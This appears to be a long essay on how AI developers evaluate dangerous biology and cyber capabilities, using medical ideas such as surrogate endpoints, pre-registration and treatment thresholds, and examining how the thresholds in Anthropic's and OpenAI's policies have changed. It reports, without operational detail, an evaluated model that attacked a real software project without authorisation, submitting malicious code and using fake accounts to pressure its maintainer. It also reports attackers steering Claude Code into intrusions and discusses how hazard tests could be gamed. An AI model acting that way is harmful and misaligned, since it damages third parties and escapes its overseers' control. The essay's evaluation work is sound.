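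Later models can stop giving wrong advice, even if they can't quickly improve a user's manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly written questions better. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Their null result applies to mid-2025 models used by novices with four hours of training, so it would be a mistake to clear a 2026 model based on it.

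### Uplift on a computer

Novices gained much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), where all the work was done on a computer. The study covered eight sets of biology tasks, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had the internet but no models on three of the four tests with an expert comparison.

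The scores behind the multiplier were low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts average accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so the assisted novices still got most answers wrong. The study was also fairly small. Ten people without a scientific background did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models, and 47 people with a scientific or technical background did the programming tasks.

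Models working alone often outscored the novices using them. An uplift trial can therefore understate how much a model helps someone who knows how to use it or who copies its answers.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two biology studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That seems plausible, though the studies also differed in their participants and scoring. How closely an uplift trial relates to harm depends on the task it uses. Zhang and colleagues mostly measured performance on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test, so their trial examined how well people answer questions with a model's help, but not how well they do laboratory work.

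Developers' own trials have usually been smaller still. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier studies with as few as 8 to 10 participants. They also describe Anthropic's trials in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons. Notable uplift in those trials contributed to the company's decision in May 2025 to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. The laboratory trial began the next month and found no significant effect with the same generation of models. The results are compatible because Anthropic's trials tested planning, while the later trial tested laboratory work.

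### A null result that lasted a few months

Cybersecurity shows most clearly how quickly a null result can go out of date. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial with 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made no significant difference to whether people in the trial completed three simulated attacks. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI.

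As in the biology laboratory, the models seemed to help people get started. Novices gained most on the opening questions, and their completion rate on the easiest attack rose by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Refusals hindered some people. Half of those with AI access met at least one refusal, and of those who did, 40% needed three or more follow-up requests.

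RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run programs on its own, using models available in April 2026. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) found that it solved every challenge in under an hour, with simple prompts that required no cyber knowledge (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). Running the whole set cost less than $20. RAND published the trial on 28 May and the retest on 25 June. Because the models used in the retest were already available in April, the trial's reassuring result was obsolete when it came out.

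The new tool also changed what was being tested. In the trial, a person carried out the attack with a chatbot's advice, while in the retest the model carried it out and the person mostly watched. Once a model can complete a task alone, the user's skill matters little and a trial of novices is less informative. The user's skill still matters more in biology laboratories, because someone has to do the physical work or have access to machines that can.

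### When a good sign goes with a bad outcome

All evidence other than a real incident is what medical researchers call a surrogate endpoint, a measurable result used in place of the outcome that matters. The best-known warning about surrogates comes from a heart medicine trial.

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. Doctors first gave 2,309 patients a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, and it did in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients, for whom the drug had succeeded on the surrogate measure of suppressing extra beats, entered the main part of the trial, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

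According to *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.5. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. The final count, in NEJM Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about 48 extra deaths for every 1,000 people treated.

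The extra heartbeats did predict death, but it was a mistake to assume that removing them would remove the danger. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* therefore sets out two requirements for a valid surrogate. Patients with worse values should have worse outcomes, and treatments that improve the surrogate should improve the outcome by a corresponding amount. For systolic blood pressure, the second requirement is supported by an analysis of many randomised trials that related changes in blood pressure to changes in deaths.

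AI benchmarks have little evidence of either kind. The second requirement matters most when a developer tries to make a model safer. Suppose a company removes virology papers from a model's training data and its score on a virology test drops by half. A user might still restore the lost ability by giving the model those papers to read. To find out, the company would need to run an uplift trial with both versions of the model, and none of the trials described here did that.

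Even when a trial measures a real outcome, people can apply its results too broadly. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors later applied the arrhythmia result to patients with several other heart conditions, although the trial had enrolled only heart attack survivors. Applying the 2025 laboratory result to 2026 models, or to trained biologists, would be the same kind of error.

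### What cyber evidence can confirm

Cybersecurity has something closer to outcome data, because testers could check whether Astra's attack on a browser worked. Real attackers have also been using models for some time. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in September 2025 in which attackers manipulated Claude Code into trying to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The model carried out much of the attack itself.

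Some incidents in 2026 began as tests. OpenAI's models had compromised another company's systems, as described earlier, and in July Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an evaluation by UK AISI. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute had given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, but had not authorized the attack. The institute reported no resulting harm and has since tightened the security of its tests. Such incidents are hard to dismiss as evidence of what a model can do outside a simulation, but nobody should cause them deliberately to get that evidence.

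Some checks are therefore possible in cybersecurity but not in biology:

| Question | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model's work succeed? | Run the attack on an isolated copy of real software | Test harmless substitutes only |
| Does a benchmark predict success? | Compare scores with the number of new flaws that testers confirm | Compare scores with results on harmless laboratory tasks |
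| Do tests resemble real misuse? | Compare them with hundreds of recorded cases | Compare them with a handful of ambiguous cases |

The second check would be the most useful for a case definition. Evaluators could give many models the same programs and the same budget, then count the new flaws each model finds that testers confirm. They could then measure how well a cheap benchmark separates models that succeed from those that don't. This would give the benchmark's sensitivity and specificity, at least for those programs and that budget.

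Even a confirmed flaw is only a surrogate for damage, because the software's maker may fix it before anyone exploits it, and a real company may notice the intruder. Sperisen and colleagues therefore recommend adding active defenders to future tests. They also point out that AI may be strengthening defence, which a test of attack alone can't detect.

### Counting incidents

Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched their users' actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. It concluded that attackers were increasingly using AI in the later, more complex stages of an operation. An evaluator could use the same catalogue to check whether a benchmark covers those stages.

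The record is much thinner for biology. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that five of the cases could have supported the development of biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more potent, which some scientists do to prepare for pandemics. Anthropic found it difficult to determine intent and did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat, so a clinician might grade them "possible".

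These collections are not random samples. The 832 accounts include only those for which Anthropic had enough detail. An Associated Press story carried by WDBO quotes the company as saying that the cases in its misuse report are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Neither collection includes skilled attackers who avoid detection. The published cases show that certain kinds of misuse happen, but not how often.

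### How little a clean record proves

#### Too few cases

Suppose that each of *n* independent cases has the same probability *p* of leading to a catastrophe, and none does. The chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

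| Cases without harm | Highest compatible rate, exact | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

If we treat each release of a leading model as one case, 30 releases without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a risk of nearly 10% per release. Showing that the risk is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 releases without one.

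Even that calculation overstates the evidence. Models from the same company share training methods and safeguards, so 30 releases may carry no more information than 10 independent ones. Each new model is also more capable than the last, and the safety of weaker models is little evidence that a stronger one is safe. Counting users or conversations instead of releases would make *n* very large, but almost none of those users are trying to build a weapon.

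#### Safeguards that work

Effective safeguards can hide much of the evidence that a model is dangerous. Suppose a model is either harmless or dangerous, we initially think each is equally likely, and people make 1,000 serious attempts to misuse it. If it is dangerous and has no safeguards, each attempt has a 2% chance of success.

| Successes that safeguards prevent | Expected successes with a dangerous model | Chance of no successes | Probability that the model is dangerous if there are none |
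|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 95% | 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% | 45% |

A record of no harm would nearly prove a model harmless if it had no safeguards, but the record is almost useless as evidence when the safeguards are very good, because even a dangerous model would probably have caused no harm. A developer that relaxed the safeguards because nothing had gone wrong would be removing the likely cause of its good record.

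Records of attempts that safeguards blocked provide some of this information. They show that people are trying to misuse the model and roughly for what purpose, but not whether the model's answers would have worked.

#### Models that change faster than trials

Anthropic has supported a large laboratory trial but found the results ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial finished on 22 August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. New models also became available to participants during the trial, GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before.

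Doctors can apply the results of a trial from several years ago because a new patient's heart works much like the participants' hearts. Results from a trial of one AI model may not apply to its successor, which may differ in exactly the ability under study. Faster trials would help, but they require shorter tasks, which are usually less closely related to the harm.

### Partial remedies

One remedy is to check whether early tests predicted the results of later trials. Before the 2025 laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The actual figures were 6.6% without models and 5.2% with them. The forecasters underestimated the difficulty of the work and overestimated the benefit of the models, which is a good reason to be cautious about untested expert ratings.

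Benchmarks need the same check, but the trials so far can't provide it. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for high scores on biology benchmarks, and participants could switch freely between them. A better trial would give some participants a strong model and others a weak one, then test whether the gap in benchmark scores matched the gap in results. It would need fewer participants if it used tasks that about half of them complete rather than tasks that almost everyone fails. Cell culture was close to that rate in 2025, although success at cell culture alone is a long way from making a weapon.

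Evaluators can also run new tests on old models. If the mid-2025 models score above the danger threshold on a new biology test, its designers should doubt the threshold, because novices who used those models in a laboratory trial gained little. The trial was too imprecise to establish these models as certain non-cases, but they are among the few whose effect on novices anyone has measured in a laboratory. Developers would have to keep retired models available for this testing.

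Evaluators can also do the reverse and run old challenges on new models, as RAND did in cybersecurity. Rodriguez and colleagues did something similar in biology, checking whether newer models still made the mistakes that had held participants back. These exercises don't replace a new trial, but they are quick ways to find out whether an old null result still deserves any weight, and a developer could repeat them with every release.

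Laws are beginning to require some of the missing incident data. California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and from January 2027 New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. The reports would be more useful for validating thresholds if they also included the model involved, the safeguards active at the time, the model's scores on earlier tests, and the number of similar attempts the company had blocked. The vaccine researchers who counted cases of anaphylaxis could calculate a rate because they knew how many doses people had received. A regulator with only a count of incidents could not tell whether misuse had increased or detection had improved.

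## Fixing the criteria before the results are known

Even with better incident reports, developers could wait to see a model's results before deciding which ones count. Drug trials had the same problem. Medicine's main remedy is pre-registration, in which researchers publish or deposit their outcome measures, cut-offs and analysis plan before they have the data.

### What a late choice does to a rule

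Suppose researchers test a useless drug and measure 12 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If the researchers can choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they will often have a significant difference to report without falsifying anything.

A developer that judges its own model usually gains from a negative result, so it is tempted instead to make the criteria harder to meet. In the earlier invented example of five independent signs, a rule that required three of them caught 94% of true cases. Suppose the published rule still requires three, but the developer can raise the requirement to four or five whenever that would clear the model. Then the only models sure to be flagged are those with all five signs, which make up 33% of the dangerous ones.

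The choice of test items can have a similar effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains that CoBench, Anthropic's test of whether a model could replace its researchers, leaves out the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably. Suppose a model reliably solves 50 of 100 problems and gets half of the rest right. It would score 75% on the full set but 50% on the filtered one. A threshold of 85% on the full set would correspond to 70% on the filtered one. The filter is reasonable, because problems that every strong model solves don't help distinguish between them, but an 85% threshold means little unless the filter is fixed too. Anthropic published its 85% threshold alongside scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model. Outsiders can treat the threshold as fixed in advance for Mythos 5.1, but not for those three models.

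The weight given to each criterion is even easier to adjust. In June, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Anthropic called this the strongest sign of CB-2 ability from any single evaluation. It still concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, because the model was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. That conclusion may well be right, but a reader can't tell whether strong ideas would have counted as much for a positive verdict as weak ideas counted against one.

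### Evidence from drug trials

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The last two rows below come from a rough sorting of the main outcomes it lists.

| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
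|---|---|---|
| Registered before publication | 0 of 30 | 25 of 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 of 30 (57%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Benefit, where the outcome was death or illness | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Benefit, where it was a surrogate such as blood pressure | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of these trials might have looked successful, which is not far from the earlier rate.

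However, all of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin accept that ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become directly involved in running most of its trials. Kaplan and Irvin think a shortage of good new drugs is a less likely explanation, because nearly all the treatments had done well enough in earlier studies to win approval. The later trials did not compare drugs with tougher alternatives, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. They did rely less on surrogates, but the table shows that benefits also became much rarer among trials that measured death or illness. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change.

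Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) give more direct evidence in *COMPare* that researchers change their outcomes. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each with its protocol or registry entry. In 58 (87%), the researchers had dropped, added or reclassified outcomes without declaring it. Thirteen trials left out at least one planned main outcome entirely.

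An undeclared change isn't always self-serving, and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes affected the trials' conclusions. They cite a 2015 review that included eight studies of this question and found that switching favoured significant results in half of the trials.

All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change outcomes if they declare and explain the change. The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Registration therefore does little unless somebody compares the plan with the report and can get discrepancies corrected. Many trials also have no registered plan to compare. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a meta-analysis, estimates that the share of published trials with a registration rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015.

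### What a registration would contain

A registration for a capability evaluation would need to settle at least these points before testing starts:

| Item | What the developer would fix |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version for each test, including any version without refusal training |
| Elicitation | Tools, time, computing budget, number of attempts, and whether the average or the best attempt counts |
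| Tests and cut-offs | Each test, how to score it, and the score that counts as a positive result |
| Combination rule | Which results, taken together, lead to each verdict |
| Refusals and failed runs | Which to count as failures, which to repeat and which to leave out |
| Missing data | What to do if a tester or a member of staff gives no answer |
| Judges | Who decides, what they stand to gain, and how they settle disagreements |
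| Consequences | The safeguards that follow from each verdict, and by when |

The handling of missing data has already caused a problem. In a review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also recommended a larger sample, which would reduce the effect of any single answer.

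Anthropic already does some of this with its cutoffs for a "notable" result on automated biology tests. After several rounds of the sequence-design test, it found that two new scoring methods better distinguished recent models. It reported the new scores but continued to apply its cutoffs to the old ones, though it would have been easy to switch.

The choice of judges needs more work. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk report. The same two people propose changes to the policy, including the wording of thresholds, and the board approves those changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

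Some of these details could help an attacker or spoil a test. A developer could deposit them with an outside body, publish the rest, and let that body confirm later that nothing had changed.

A registration also has to allow for unexpected findings, such as the two previously unknown flaws that Astra found during a test of known ones. Researchers can report unplanned outcomes from a drug trial as long as they label them as unplanned. A developer could adopt a stricter rule under which unplanned evidence can make a verdict more cautious at any time, but less cautious only if an outside judge agrees.

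### Reporting standards do a different job

Developers already have a standard for describing their tests after running them. STREAM, published in 2025 after consultation with 23 experts, sets out what a model report should disclose about chemical and biological benchmarks, including what each one tests, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions. A report that followed STREAM closely would cover much of the table above, and outsiders could compare companies more easily.

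But a developer writes a model report after testing the model, so even a complete report could describe a cut-off that the developer chose after seeing the results. STREAM is closer to CONSORT than to a trial registry, and the 2015 audit showed that endorsing CONSORT guaranteed little.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors define the measures themselves instead of checking the ones a company has picked, and that audit findings lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. An auditor has less to gain from a reassuring result than the developer does. But auditors who chose their cut-offs after seeing the scores could also fool themselves, so they should register their plans too.

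### Thresholds that moved

A registration can fix the tests, but the threshold may change between models. Anthropic's public log of changes makes revisions to its policy unusually easy to follow.

| Version | Change | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaced tests specified in advance with an argument that the model is far enough from the threshold | After a year under the first policy |
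| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders | Anthropic switched on ASL-3 later that month |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Dropped the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, and defined dramatic acceleration as two years of progress in one | Two weeks after Anthropic called the entry-level threshold increasingly hard to rule out |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Compared the pace of progress with what it would have been without AI | The month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview |
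| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Rewrote CB-2 | Two weeks before the release of Mythos 5 |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Also compared the pace with the fastest earlier period | One week before the date that the August risk report covers up to |

#### Novel weapons

Until May, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since then, a model has had to substitute for scarce experts, which narrows the threshold. But the new version also broadens it by requiring damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse, rather than potential damage "far beyond" that of catastrophes such as COVID-19.

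Two weeks later, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the new threshold, though much less clearly than earlier models had. It also thought the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams' work on novel biological weapons and materially improve their chances of success, which is close to what the first half of the old definition described. It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 would have met the whole of the old definition, because that definition set a higher bar for damage.

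Anthropic said it made the change to track the threat more closely, and the phrase "significantly help" is vague. The change didn't weaken protection, since Anthropic added new biology safeguards to the public version of the model, but it may have changed the verdict that outsiders saw.

#### AI research

The effect of the changes to the AI research threshold is easier to calculate. In these invented cases, the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024 is 1, the fastest sustained pace before AI began to contribute is 1.3, and AI is the likely cause of any speed-up.

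| Case | Pace with AI | Pace without AI | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 1.0 | 0.5 | Not crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Fast progress | 2.2 | 1.0 | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| Faster progress | 2.8 | 1.0 | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

Anthropic gave the first case as its reason for the July change, arguing that if AI is only offsetting a slowdown, progress may well continue at the same pace instead of accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but the new wording also excludes the second case, where progress has more than doubled by the older measures. Since version 3.4 kept the April comparison and added another, its test for acceleration can only be harder to meet than the one in version 3.1. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought in August that AI was speeding up its progress, but not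 quite by a factor of 2. If the true figure is close to 2, the choice of baseline could determine whether the test is met.

Even the description of a change can be disputed. Anthropic described the April edits on its website as minor clarifications that did not significantly change the substance. The log inside the policy differs slightly, where the new wording of the AI research threshold is described as involving "some substantive changes".

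#### OpenAI's 2025 revision

OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. The new version reduced the number of risk levels from four to two, stopped tracking persuasion as a category of dangerous capability, and allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI had previously rated several of its models medium risk for persuasion, so it already had results in the category it dropped. The day after the revision, it released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it judged under the new version, and reported that neither reached the High level in any category.

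#### What the timing can prove

None of this establishes that either company moved a threshold to clear a model. Testing a model is also the best way to discover that a definition is badly worded, so honest corrections will tend to come just before a release too, and outsiders can't distinguish them from changes made to clear the model.

Mowshowitz expects developers to rewrite a threshold, or find a way around it, if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far. He would let developers relax a rule when they have good evidence, but wants a much higher bar while a decision is pending.

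### Revising a rule without losing the comparison

The best argument against fixing criteria in advance is that they go out of date within months. When Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024, it argued that they could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. For example, Anthropic replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy in its first policy with tasks it considered better, and then had to list this improvement among the ways it might have broken that policy.

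This is a good argument against fixing tests for years, but a registration needs to last for only one round of testing. A developer could write new criteria for every model, as long as it registered them before the tests began.

Threshold definitions have to last longer, and medicine has a useful way of revising its own definitions. Committees issue dated revisions, and researchers then apply the old and new versions to the same patients. These comparisons showed that the 2023 Duke criteria for endocarditis identify more cases than the earlier version but also produce more false positives. If researchers had used different patients for each version, part of the difference might have come from the patients.

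A developer could do the same with models. Suppose it revises a threshold and applies both versions to its last 12 models:

| | New version: crossed | New version: not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: crossed | 3 | 2 |
| Old version: not crossed | 0 | 7 |

Ten verdicts stay the same and the other two change from crossed to not crossed, so the revision has made the threshold harder to cross, whatever the developer intended. The developer would then have to explain why those two models should never have counted as crossing it. The explanation might be convincing, but readers could check it against two named models instead of having only a general claim that the new wording is better.

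This comparison can only show which verdicts the revision changes and in which direction. It can't establish which version is more accurate, because that would require a reference diagnosis for each model. The endocarditis researchers had one for each patient, but nobody has one for models.

Anthropic has already done parts of this. It reported scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on both the old and the updated Virology Capabilities Test. It also replaced its threshold for entry-level AI research with one about misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and it believes several past models would meet the new threshold. That change therefore seems to have made the threshold easier to meet, unlike the July revision.

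Judging a model under both the old and new wording of a threshold matters most when the wording changes while that model is being tested. The developer could publish both verdicts and follow the stricter one until the next release. With Mythos 5, this would have placed little extra burden on Anthropic, which was adding safeguards anyway.

### Training towards the criteria

Developers can tailor their models to published criteria, and on a hazard test, unlike an ordinary benchmark, a low score is more convenient for them. A company could train a model to fail the kinds of question in a public virology test while leaving most of the model's related knowledge intact. This can also happen unintentionally. A team that compares several training runs and keeps the one with the lowest hazard score may be selecting for poor performance on that test instead of for safety.

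Sealed tests, which an outside body keeps secret, make this harder and can also reveal it. If a model scores 20% on 100 public questions and 55% on 100 sealed ones of equal difficulty, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the public score is probably too low. A 10-point gap would be much less informative, because chance could easily produce it with so few questions.

Sealed tests also become less reliable with use. If the questions pass through the developer's servers, its staff may be able to read them in the logs. Even without seeing the questions, a developer can adapt to the test by submitting several versions of a model and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose it submits ten equally capable versions whose scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest score will be about 4.6 points below their true level on average. A registration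 should therefore limit the number of submissions and require the developer to report every score.

Independent judges can help decide the parts of a verdict that tests can't settle. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that standard contracts prevent companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Anthropic's policy has similar conditions, including that outside reviewers have no financial interest in the company.

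But the policy requires an outside review only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold and also redacts important parts of its risk report, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. If Anthropic wrongly concluded that a model had not crossed it, a review that might catch the mistake would be compulsory only if the Trust requested one. A registered trigger could avoid this by requiring a review whenever a result came close to the cut-off, for example when the estimated speed-up of AI research passed 1.5.

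## Setting the cut-off: a draft case definition for cyber capability

A trigger such as 1.5 times the old pace of research is easy to register, but somebody has to choose the number. Doctors have the same problem when they decide how likely a disease must be before they treat it. In the 1970s two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, showed that in general this decision depends on the evidence and on the harm done by each possible mistake, treating a healthy patient or leaving a sick one untreated.

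### When to act on suspicion

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability *p*, and no further test is available. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and *C* the net cost of treating one who doesn't. Treatment brings a gain of *B* with probability *p* and a loss of *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it does more good than harm when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

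Rearranging this gives the treatment threshold:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + *B*/*C*), so it depends only on the ratio of benefit (*B*) to cost (*C*).

*How do physicians decide to treat* explains the model with the example of antibiotics for possible strep throat, and the Centor data can supply the probabilities. Doctors who agree on every probability can still disagree about the cut-off, because it depends on how they weigh benefit against harm. A doctor who thinks a needless course of penicillin does as much harm as a needed one does good has a threshold of 50%, and would treat only adults with all four signs, 57% of whom had strep in the 2012 data. If the benefit is twice the harm, the threshold falls to 33% and a score of 3 (38%) is enough. If it is four times the harm, the threshold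 is 20% and a score of 2 (21%) just passes.

More serious diseases have more extreme treatment thresholds, either low or high. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. They want to be almost certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

AI safeguards differ in the same way. In this invented example, releasing a dangerous model with no extra safeguards would do 100 units of harm on average. Screening requests and vetting users would prevent 80 of those units, but would have drawbacks equal to 2 units of harm whether or not the model is dangerous. Withholding the model from everyone would prevent the other 20 units, but would add drawbacks equal to 12 more.

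| Safeguard | Harm prevented if the model is dangerous | Cost | *B* | *C* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and vetting | 80 | 2 | 78 | 2 | 2.5% |
| Withholding the model as well | 20 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 60% |

The developer should screen requests if there is at least a 2.5% chance that the model is dangerous, but should withhold the model only if danger is more likely than not. The threshold for withholding is high partly because screening already removes most of the harm. If screening didn't work, withholding would prevent all 100 units of harm and its threshold would drop to 12%.

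The thresholds also depend heavily on the figure of 100. If the harm were ten times as large, they would fall to 0.25% and 6%. Someone who thinks a model could help start a pandemic will therefore want costly safeguards even on weak evidence. Someone who expects almost nobody to misuse it will not, and testing the model cannot settle their disagreement.

Nobody can put a reliable number on such harms. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, avoid the need for one by rearranging the formula. They start from the probability, *p*, and work out how much worse a missed case would have to be than a false alarm to justify acting. The ratio is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, so at a probability of 20% a missed case has to be at least four times as bad.

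In Nixon and colleagues' example, a healthy woman of 40 has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics make sense only if leaving her untreated would be at least about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. Nixon and colleagues judge that it would not be, and recommend waiting. A developer that estimates a 5% chance that its model has a dangerous capability could ask whether missing it would be at least 19 times as bad as restricting a harmless model. If the capability were helping someone build a weapon that could kill thousands of people, most people would probably say yes.

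Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the formula fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, because the outcome then enters the calculation twice. For an AI model, *p* should be the probability that the model has the capability, and the chance that anyone will misuse it belongs in the estimate of harm. A developer that also lowers *p* because misuse seems unlikely counts the low chance of misuse twice.

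#### Who sets the values

A developer bears much of the loss from a delayed release, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger, so the developer's values are a poor basis for the ratio. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable. Other industries already have such limits. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear guidance treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

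Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies use limits of this kind to help set capability thresholds, but not as a strict rule, because estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable. The treatment threshold has the same weakness. Its main use for now is to make a developer state which downsides it is comparing.

### The zone where testing comes first

A doctor can often order another test before deciding whether to treat. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by Pauker and Kassirer, added this option and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease, with testing the best choice only between them. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing, because the disease would still be likely enough to treat even after a negative result.

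Both limits follow from comparing average outcomes. If a test costs *T*, and Se and Sp are its sensitivity and specificity, then

lower limit = ((1 − Sp) × *C* + *T*) ÷ ((1 − Sp) × *C* + Se × *B*)

upper limit = (Sp × *C* − *T*) ÷ (Sp × *C* + (1 − Se) × *B*).

Suppose the developer in the invented example has a test that costs 0.2 units, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Safeguard | Don't test or act | Test first | Act without waiting for the test |
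|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and vetting | Below 0.6% | 0.6% to 9% | Above 9% |
| Withholding the model as well | Below 18% | 18% to 85% | Above 85% |

At a probability of 30%, the developer should start screening immediately but run the test before deciding whether to withhold the model, because withholding is a much greater burden than screening.

Testing is worthwhile only if a result could change the decision. A pass on a test that nearly every strong model passes will rarely change it. Reducing a graded result to pass or fail can also make further testing look less useful than it is. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) finds that this simplification leads doctors to test too little. A developer that records only whether a score reached the cut-off could make the same mistake.

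The calculation also leaves out any harm done during the wait. This is reasonable for most sore throats, but less safe for a model that a company already uses internally or that somebody might steal.

### What false alarms cost

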